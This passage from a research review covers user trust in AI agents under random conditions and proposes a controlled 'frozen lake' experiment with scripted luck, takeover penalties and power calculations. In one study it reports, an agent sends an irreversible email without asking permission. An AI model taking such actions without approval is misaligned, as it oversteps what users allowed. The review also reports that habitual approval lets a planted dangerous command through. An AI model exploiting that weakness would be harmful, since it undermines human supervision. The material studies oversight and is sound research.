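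Participants stated whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table shows calibration in the group that could change nothing, and how often the task ended correctly in that group and in the group that could change both plan and actions:

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct result, no user control | Correct result, full user control |
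|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted most plans, whether or not they were sound. Letting them edit the plan or control the actions did not significantly improve the calibration of their trust overall. Controlling the actions helped in the task of planning a trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary. But in the alarm task, participants who could edit the plan did worse than those who could not, because some of them introduced errors into a correct plan.

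The credit card task shows a weakness in the measure. The plan was flawed, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet it led to the correct result 78 percent of the time without any help. Participants were judging whether the plan would work, while the researchers were grading its quality. These two judgements would differ even more in a random environment, so researchers would have to ask participants about each one.

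Trust also depends on what the agent is about to do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
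| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The 20 students trusted the agent least, and wanted most strongly to approve its actions, when it sent an email that nobody could take back. All of them mentioned that it had sent the email without asking. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such reaction, probably because the students could verify the answer before acting on it.

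The experiment cannot show that irreversibility alone caused the difference. The email also reached another person, and students rated it the least successful of the five results, which would lower trust anyway. The finding is still relevant to random environments, because bad luck does more harm when an action can't be undone. A user who requires the agent to ask before making a payment may fully trust its choices and only want a chance to stop if the price has changed.

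In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) presented 30 people with scenarios in which an agent helped without being asked. Trust fell sharply after the agent once took more or less initiative than the user wanted, even though the result was correct, and did not always recover when the agent returned to the preferred behaviour. An experiment on bad luck would need to separate this effect from the effect of luck, for instance by having the agent ask permission equally often in every condition.

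### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Most field data come from programmers, whose approval depends heavily on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans.

The 97 percent is a poor measure of trust, because many people approve requests out of habit. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

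More experienced users rely on the agent more and interrupt it more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so a low interruption rate can be a sign of close supervision.

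*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work afterwards in about 46 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. These developers are early adopters, and other users may behave differently. The paper sorts objections into corrections, rejections and reports of failure, but these categories don't distinguish problems caused by the model from problems caused by its environment. The logs include the tools' responses, though, so one could check whether users interrupt more often after a bad edit than after a time-out.

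Many programmers also watch the agent as it works. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent of developers reported watching its output and stepping in when needed, and 65 percent wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. They intervened mainly when the agent strayed from the task. Participants in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) followed the agent's work in real time for 84 percent of their requests. People who watch can see an error message from a website or tool as it appears, which they might miss if they came back an hour later and saw only that the task had failed.

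### What is still extrapolation

Researchers did not deliberately vary the randomness of the agent's environment in any of these user studies or field data sets. Quan and Chin's experiment comes closest, but their assistant had little chance to fail visibly.

The main evidence that users forgive a failure with an outside cause comes from Luo and colleagues' study of 16 passengers, who always received a true explanation. A language-model agent usually writes its own explanation, which may be wrong, so users may have less reason to believe it. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people turn to their own judgement when results are hard to predict, but they studied single forecasts, and nobody has tested whether the finding extends to bookings or code. Bayes' rule applies to any agent, but users need to know the odds of bad luck to use it, and they rarely know those odds for live websites.

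The takeover rule may even favour the user more often here. Ding and Wang argue that websites suit people, who can tolerate shuffled search results and slow pages that disrupt an agent. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds in 95 percent of attempts without bad luck and the user in 80 percent. If disruptions spoil 30 percent of the agent's attempts and 10 percent of the user's, their success rates fall to 66.5 and 72 percent. The user should then take over unless the drawbacks of switching outweigh this gain.

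## Which experiments can separate a random environment from a worse agent?

A researcher can study a random environment by having one group of people supervise an agent on firm ice and another group supervise the same agent on slippery ice, then comparing how much they trust it. Making the ice slippery also changes several other things that could affect trust, so the researcher needs further comparisons to tell these influences apart.

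### Four changes at once

Suppose a researcher builds new maps for the frozen lake, which Farama Foundation's program allows. Each crossing starts with six moves over open ice, where slips do no harm, and ends with six moves along a bridge of ice with holes on both sides. If each move has a 5.8 percent chance of slipping, an agent that always steers along the bridge reaches the end 70 percent of the time (0.942^6). With so few slips, the move that looks best on the bridge is always the best one, which isn't true at the game's default setting.

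The good agent always steers along the bridge. The flawed agent uses an outdated map and steers into a hole on three maps in ten. Participants see only the squares next to the agent and have a limited number of moves, so suppose that on their own they would complete 80 percent of crossings on firm ice. Slippery ice then makes these differences:

| | Firm ice | Slippery ice |
|---|---|---|
| Good agent's success rate | 100% | 70% |
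| Slips that participants see in 20 crossings | 0 | About 13 |
| Participant's own success rate | 80% | 56% |
| What a fall reveals | The agent is flawed | A fall is 1.7 times as likely from the flawed agent |

If trust is lower on slippery ice, the cause could be the agent's lower success rate, its erratic path or the greater difficulty of the task. Understanding the ice should have the opposite effect, because people who understand it should lose less trust after each fall. Comparing the two groups gives only the sum of these effects, and could show no difference if two of them cancel out.

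The same problem arises whenever the agent and its environment change together. In the naval game that Parakh and Feigh used to study misplaced blame, players had well-trained AI advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. If players trusted the advisers equally in all the games, they may have ignored the advisers' quality, or the easy games may have made poor advisers look better.

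### Crossing the agent with the ice

The standard remedy is to test both agents on both kinds of ice. These are their success rates:

| | Firm ice | Slippery ice |
|---|---|---|
| Good agent | 100% | 70% |
| Flawed agent | 70% | 49% |

This design separates the average effects of the ice and the agent's quality. It also shows whether people are worse at telling the two agents apart on slippery ice, as they reasonably might be after only a few crossings. But the effect of the ice still combines the effects of the lower success rate, the erratic path and the harder task.

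*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) crossed how an agent moved with how well it performed. Eighty people each searched a hidden grid for odd circles 63 times, alongside an automated searcher. The searcher swept the grid row by row, moved at random or went straight to each target, and it reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the targets it found. People trusted more capable searchers more, and an earlier analysis by two of the researchers found that people also preferred movements that were easier to follow. That suggests an erratic path can lower trust by itself. But a searcher that moves at random may also find fewer targets, so the two factors were not fully independent.

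The table of success rates also contains a matched pair, the good agent on slippery ice and the flawed agent on firm ice, which both succeed 70 percent of the time. If people trust the two agents equally, they may be judging by results alone. If they trust the good agent more, they have noticed that its falls have a different cause. The two conditions still differ in other ways, because on slippery ice the agent's path looks more erratic and the participant's own task is harder.

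The question participants are asked also matters, because expecting 70 percent success is correct for both agents as long as the ice stays the same. A better question is how many of the next ten crossings each agent would complete on firm ice. The right answer is ten for the good agent and seven for the flawed one. Someone who answers seven for both has wrongly blamed the good agent's steering for failures caused by the ice.

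People can only give the right answer if they have seen the agents do something that shows how good they are. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained two programs to steer a simulated car. The first crashed once in 700 time steps and the second once in 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both programs in one of three ways and then said whether they would take control in various situations.

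People who saw each program in the situations where, by the program's own estimates, its choice mattered most were more inclined to take control from the worse one. People who saw a one-minute drive or random situations did not reliably make this distinction. So if participants trust two matched agents equally, the researcher has to check that they had a chance to see the difference.

### Changing only the cause or only the luck

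A researcher can also show everyone the same failure and change only its cause. Luo and colleagues did this with a simulated car that announced either a traffic jam or a sensor error. On the lake, the good agent might slide left into a hole, or the flawed agent might steer into it. The two falls look identical if no arrow shows the agent's intention, and a truthful message can name the cause.

Only the message differs, so any difference in trust must come from it. The comparison shows how people respond to a cause once they believe it, but not which cause they would have suspected without the message, or whether they would believe an agent with a reason to make excuses.

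Another option is to keep the agent and the odds the same and script the luck, so that the same policy has good luck for some participants and bad luck for others. Participants must know the odds and see how the agent steers, or they could reasonably treat a bad run as evidence about the agent's quality. If they have both kinds of information, any effect of the results on how they rate its steering is outcome bias. Gurney and colleagues' scripted robot gave everyone the same advice, but participants' own choices still affected their results. Scripting the luck removes that influence if participants only watch.

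*Lessons from Luck* (2026) provides a template for this design, although it tested language models instead of people. The study used 256 artificial worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools of known reliability. In a scripted earlier attempt, an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the result was assigned separately, so a good choice could fail and a bad one could succeed. The study then tested whether a lesson that a model wrote about the attempt changed which tool the same model chose next.

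An experiment can also make slips harmless by giving the bridge wide margins of safe ice, so that the agent slides about as often but never falls. Comparing this with firm ice isolates the effect of an erratic path, because the agent always succeeds in both cases. This comparison cannot show whether people would dislike the same movements more if each slip were dangerous.

### Changing what people know

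If people lose trust because they do not realise how much depends on chance, telling them the odds should help. A researcher can test this by telling half of the participants that slips ruin three in ten crossings and telling the others nothing. Both groups watch the same crossings, which isolates the effect of the information. But if the information has no effect, participants may have misunderstood the odds, disbelieved them or forgotten them when they saw a fall.

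*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) used a similar comparison in a lie-detection task with AI advisers of low, medium and high quality. People who did not know an adviser's quality switched to its answer about equally often for all three. When people knew the quality, they followed the low- and medium-quality advisers less, and the high-quality one as much as before. The experiment disclosed the adviser's quality, not the randomness of the environment. It therefore shows that information about reliability can change reliance, but not that people can excuse an agent's failure based on how likely the environment was to cause it.

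Someone who knows how often the agent slips may still be unable to tell whether a particular fall was caused by a slip or by the agent's choice. To test whether this affects trust, the researcher can show some participants an arrow with the agent's intended direction before each move, and show others only its path. If the arrows don't change trust, the researcher can check whether participants looked at them by asking where the agent had tried to go.

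### Measuring the alternative to the agent

Slippery ice also makes the task harder for the participant, which may affect takeovers even if trust stays the same. A block of solo crossings measures how well each person does without the agent. Comparing their solo performance with their own prediction shows whether their self-confidence is justified. Dekarske and colleagues had people search alone nine times before the main trials. On the lake, an early solo block would also teach people how slippery the ice is, which could weaken the effect the experiment is looking for, so the block is better placed at the end.

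The solo block should include maps on which the flawed agent makes mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) similarly compares how often people are right before and after AI advice, using only cases where the advice is wrong. Without the measurement before the advice, researchers could not tell whether people failed because the AI misled them or because they could not have solved those cases anyway.

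Varying the penalty for a takeover shows how strongly people doubt the agent. Suppose a successful crossing earns 100 points. Someone who cares only about their expected score will give up 5 points to take over only if they think it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. To give up 20 points, they must expect a gain of more than 20 percentage points. If slippery ice increases takeovers only when the penalty is small, people may just be nervous. But people who accept a large penalty may either think poorly of the agent or think highly of their own skill, so the researcher still needs the solo block and separate ratings.

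### A frozen lake for people and robots

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) turns the frozen lake into a game for people. A participant steers a simulated robot across an eight-by-eight grid, partly covered in fog. The robot can carry out the participant's command, refuse it or make a different move. Both the participant and the robot have imperfect information about which neighbouring squares are slippery. The participant can use a sensor to find out, but loses 2 points each time.

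In the first experiment, 30 people played two rounds with each of five styles of help, and the researchers analysed data from 29. Teams scored highest when the robot could take control. But most people gave the lowest ranking to the version that took control without explaining why, and preferred a robot that stopped them and explained why.

The second experiment had 28 participants, 25 of whom were included in the analysis. It compared a robot that adapted to each person, one that followed fixed rules and one that tried to make the team fail. After only two rounds with each, people trusted the adaptive robot most and the hostile one least. The game can therefore reveal differences in trust when robots differ greatly in quality.

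These results do not show how people respond to chance, because Natarajan and colleagues removed the random slips and chose certain squares where the robot always falls. The environment is therefore deterministic, and a robot with better information could avoid the hidden hazards. The robot also overrules the person, so low trust might reflect annoyance at losing control.

To study chance with this game, researchers would need to restore the random slips and have the robot steer while the participant decides whether to take over. The paid sensor could also be useful, because buying a check is a milder sign of doubt than taking over.

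The questionnaire would need a change too. One of its four trust items asks whether the robot's behaviour "can be predicted from moment to moment". On slippery ice, participants might disagree because the robot slides unpredictably, even if they trust its steering completely. A lower score would then partly reflect the slippery ice.

### One complete experiment

The following design combines these remedies, using the bridge described above. Each participant joins one of seven groups at random and watches 20 crossings with the following scripted results:

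| Group | Agent | Falls caused by slips | Falls caused by mistakes | Harmless slips | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ice | Good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless slips | Good | 0 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Slippery ice | Good | 6 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Lucky | Good | 3 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Unexplained | Good | 6 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Flawed agent, firm ice | Flawed | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Flawed agent, slippery ice | Flawed | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

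Every group with slips sees 13 of them, so the lucky group differs from the slippery ice group only in where the slips happen. The lucky script is believable, because an agent with a 70 percent success rate completes at least 17 of 20 crossings about 11 percent of the time. All groups except the unexplained one know the odds of a slip and see an arrow before each move. The unexplained group gets neither, so the design shows whether the odds and the arrow together help, but not which matters more.

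The experiment has four stages:

1. Participants practise the controls on three maps with firm ice.
2. They watch the 20 scripted crossings and cannot intervene.
3. They supervise the same agent for another 20 crossings, with slips drawn at random, and may take over at any move. The price of a takeover is 5 points on half of the crossings and 20 on the rest.
4. They make ten crossings alone on the same ice.

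The experiment should separate watching from supervising. If participants could take over from the start, attentive ones would correct the flawed agent's mistakes, and its success rate would no longer match that of the good agent on slippery ice.

During the second stage, the game should require participants to rate their trust on a slider from 0 to 100 after every crossing. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people could adjust a trust slider whenever they liked while a robot arm sorted blocks in a simulated space station. They used it for only 556 of the robot's 2,061 attempts, and ratings became much more frequent once the robot had placed the block. An optional slider would therefore leave many gaps, and might mostly record reactions to results.

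On five crossings, the game also pauses halfway along the bridge so that players can rate how well the agent has steered so far. They rate the same steering again after seeing the result. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes this method, which comes from research on outcome bias. If the agent slips after the first rating and the second rating is lower, only the result can explain the change. The game should not collect both ratings on every crossing, because people who have just given a rating may repeat it to seem consistent.

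At the end of the second stage, participants estimate how many of the next ten crossings the agent would complete on the same ice and on firm ice, and how many they would complete themselves. The correct answers about the agent are seven and ten for the good agent on slippery ice, and seven for both questions for the flawed agent on firm ice. These questions separate expectations about the ice from judgements of the agent, which a single trust rating would combine.

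### Which takeovers are justified?

The takeover rule shows which takeovers are justified once it includes the points deducted for switching. Suppose three moves remain on the slippery bridge. A person who steers straight has an 84 percent chance of finishing (0.942³), the same as the good agent, so taking over would waste 5 or 20 points. But if the flawed agent's arrow points at a hole, the agent will fall 94 percent of the time, and taking over is clearly worth either deduction.

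Participants who see arrows also have no reason to take over until an arrow points the wrong way, as long as the game gives them time to react. Taking over from the good agent is therefore never justified, and taking over from the flawed agent is justified only when it is about to make a mistake.

The researcher should report two rates: the share of the agent's mistakes that participants prevented, and the share of its sound moves at which they took over unnecessarily. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports such ratios only for people who had an opportunity to show the behaviour. Similarly, a participant whose agent never made a mistake should have no score for preventing mistakes, rather than a score of zero.

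For more complicated maps, Huang and colleagues' method could identify the squares where a takeover matters most. They call a situation critical if the best action has a much higher expected value than the average action. Between the two holes on the original small map, assuming perfect play afterwards, the best move on firm ice leads to success 100 percent of the time, and the average over all four moves is 50 percent. On default slippery ice with unlimited moves, the figures are 53 and 40 percent. The gap shrinks from 50 to 13 percentage points because steering has less influence on slippery ice, so the researcher has to calculate the value of a takeover separately for each kind of ice.

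People will sometimes take over unnecessarily even without bad luck. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. Almost half of those who had seen the program act correctly in critical situations still said they would take control in a similar situation. The rate of unjustified takeovers on slippery ice is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate on firm ice.

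### What each explanation predicts

Four simple explanations predict different patterns of results. People may judge the agent by its steering and excuse bad luck if they can recognise it. They may judge the agent only by its outcomes, or they may dislike seeing it slide. Or they may judge its steering correctly but overestimate how well they would do on slippery ice themselves.

| Comparison | People judge steering | People judge results | People dislike slips | People overrate themselves |
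|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with harmless slips, compared with firm ice | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Trust on slippery ice, compared with the lucky group | Same | Lower | Same | Same |
| Trust in the good agent on slippery ice, compared with the flawed agent on firm ice | Higher | Same | Lower | Higher |
| Trust in the unexplained group, compared with slippery ice | Lower | Same | Same | Lower |
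| Unjustified takeovers on slippery ice, compared with firm ice | Same | More | More | More |

No single row is enough to identify the explanation. For example, more takeovers on slippery ice fit three of the four explanations. If participants also trust the agent as much as they do on firm ice, and expect to complete more crossings alone than they later do, overconfidence is the best explanation.

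Real participants will probably allow for bad luck only partly. They might trust the good agent on slippery ice more than the flawed agent on firm ice, but less than the lucky agent, and the differences would show how much they allow for luck. The flawed agent on slippery ice also tests whether they can still recognise bad steering when some falls are accidents.

The table assumes that "trust" means trust in the agent's choices. Participants who instead use the slider to report how likely the next crossing is to succeed should give lower ratings on slippery ice, which would look like judging the agent by its results. Their estimates for firm ice distinguish the two cases. Someone who expects seven successes on slippery ice and ten on firm ice has understood the agent perfectly, even if their trust rating is low.

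### Repeated ratings and carry-over

Twenty ratings from one person are not equivalent to one rating each from 20 people. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some scripts may be more alarming than others because several falls come close together. A mixed-effects model allows for both:

trust rating = group average + person's deviation + script's deviation + remaining error.

The model estimates how much people and scripts vary and accounts for that variation when comparing the groups. Natarajan and colleagues included a deviation for each person and, in their second experiment, also adjusted for the map. Scores differed between maps (p = .003), even though every map had the same number of errors in what the person and the robot could see.

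Each group needs many scripts with the same totals but different maps and different orders of success and failure. If everyone in a group saw the same script, researchers could not separate the effect of the slippery ice from the effect of that particular sequence.

In the grid search by Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, people's trust in one searcher also seems to have depended partly on the searchers that came before it. The searcher's ability changed on almost every trial for one group and only every 21 trials for the other. A model that used only the searcher's ability predicted the first group's average trust with a typical error of 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second group's with an error of 0.062. Adding information from earlier trials reduced these errors to 0.067 and 0.048.

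This kind of carry-over is the main reason to assign each participant to only one group. Testing everyone on both kinds of ice would require fewer participants, because researchers could compare each person with themselves. But someone who starts on firm ice learns that the agent steers perfectly and can then blame the ice for later falls, while someone who starts on slippery ice doesn't know this. Randomising the order would balance the number of people who start on each kind of ice, but the average would still mix two different reactions. Researchers who test everyone on both should at least analyse the first block separately.

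### What the agent would have done

When a participant takes over from the agent, researchers can't see what would have happened otherwise. If participants took over whenever the agent reached the bridge, the agent would never fall, and a researcher who counted only its own falls would conclude that it was perfect.

Companies that test self-driving cars have the same problem. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators who could take control. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not stepped in. More than 99.9 percent of these simulations ended without contact with another road user or object. These results are estimates, because Waymo had to model how other drivers would have reacted.

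Before each crossing of the lake, the program sets whether each numbered move will slip and to which side. After a takeover, it can simulate the rest of the crossing as the agent would have played it, with the same slips. This shows exactly how the agent would have finished, so the researcher can check its true success rate.

Researchers should judge a takeover by the odds at the moment of the decision, not by the replay. A participant who takes over from the good agent may avoid a slip by luck, but they could not have known it was coming. A researcher who called that takeover correct because the agent would have fallen would be showing outcome bias.

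Classifying falls requires similar care. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) proposes restarting a simulation shortly before a failure, with a changed policy, to see whether the vehicle could have avoided it. If a researcher did this on the lake and kept the original slips, a policy chosen with hindsight could avoid many falls that no agent could have foreseen. The researcher should instead draw new slips many times and compare the two policies' average success. Restarting only a move or two before the fall could also miss an earlier mistake, such as choosing the dangerous bridge when a safer one was available.

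### Why controlling for success can mislead

Comparing people who had the same results, or adding their success rate to the statistical model, may not show whether slippery ice lowers trust beyond its effect on success. The ice affects those results, and so do the participants once they can take over. People with the same results on different ice may therefore differ in other ways.

Suppose participants supervise the flawed agent and half of them are watchful. The watchful ones catch every mistake and rate their trust at 50, while the others catch none and rate it at 70. In this example, neither the ice nor the results affect trust.

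| | Firm ice | Slippery ice |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of watchful participants | 100% | 70% |
| Success rate of other participants | 70% | 49% |
| Average trust, all participants | 60 | 60 |
| Share of failed crossings with a watchful participant | 0% | 37% |
| Average trust after a failed crossing | 70 | 63 |

The overall averages correctly show that slippery ice has no effect on trust. But if the researcher compares only failed crossings, slippery ice seems to reduce trust by 7 points. This is because only inattentive people fail on firm ice, whereas some watchful people, who trust the agent less, also fail on slippery ice.

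Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that this kind of bias can be any size and in either direction. Of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals, 35 controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected, or dropped participants based on one. In nine of those 35, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment did affect the variable.

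Scripted luck avoids the problem because the researcher assigns the results at random and participants cannot influence them. It is therefore fair to compare the slippery ice group with the lucky group, but not to compare people who happened to do well in the third stage with those who did badly. Adding the previous trust rating to the model raises the same concern, since the ice has already affected that rating. This model can describe how trust changes from one crossing to the next, but it should not replace the main comparison between groups.

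Rules for excluding participants can cause the same bias. Natarajan and colleagues excluded one person from each experiment for not completing all the rounds. This probably made little difference because every participant experienced all the conditions. In an experiment with separate groups, the same rule would remove more people from the slippery ice group, and those who remained might be luckier or more patient. A better rule uses only information collected before the ice differs between groups, such as whether someone failed a practice check.

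### How many participants?

A rough calculation gives a starting point. Suppose that people's average trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that one person's ratings vary by 15 points from crossing to crossing, and that scripts differ by 5. With n participants and m scripts per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√[2(20² + 15²/20)/n + 2 × 5²/m].

An experiment has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference if the standard error is no more than the difference divided by 2.8. With 20 scripts per group, detecting a difference of 10 points requires about 80 people per group, or 560 across all seven groups.

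Adding scripts can help a great deal, but adding crossings per person would hardly help, because most of the variation is between people. With only one script per group, the standard error could never fall below 7.1 points, so no number of participants would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 people per group with 20 scripts, or about 310 with 100 scripts.

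The formula leaves out several features of the real experiment that a simulation can include. Ratings cannot exceed 100, so trust in an agent that never fails may have no room to rise. Successive ratings influence each other, and takeovers are yes-or-no decisions that may be rare. In a simulation, a program creates artificial participants, gives each one a script and generates ratings according to one of the four explanations. It then runs the planned analysis on the artificial data. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the analysis finds the difference.

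The researcher should also run the simulation with no true difference, to check that the analysis finds one no more than the intended 5 percent of the time. Each of the four explanations needs its own simulation. If simulated participants who judge only by results often produce the pattern expected from people who dislike slips, the researcher should add participants or sharpen the contrast between groups before running the experiment. A small pilot study can replace the assumed standard deviations with measured ones, but estimates from a few dozen people will be uncertain, so it is worth repeating the simulation with larger standard deviations.
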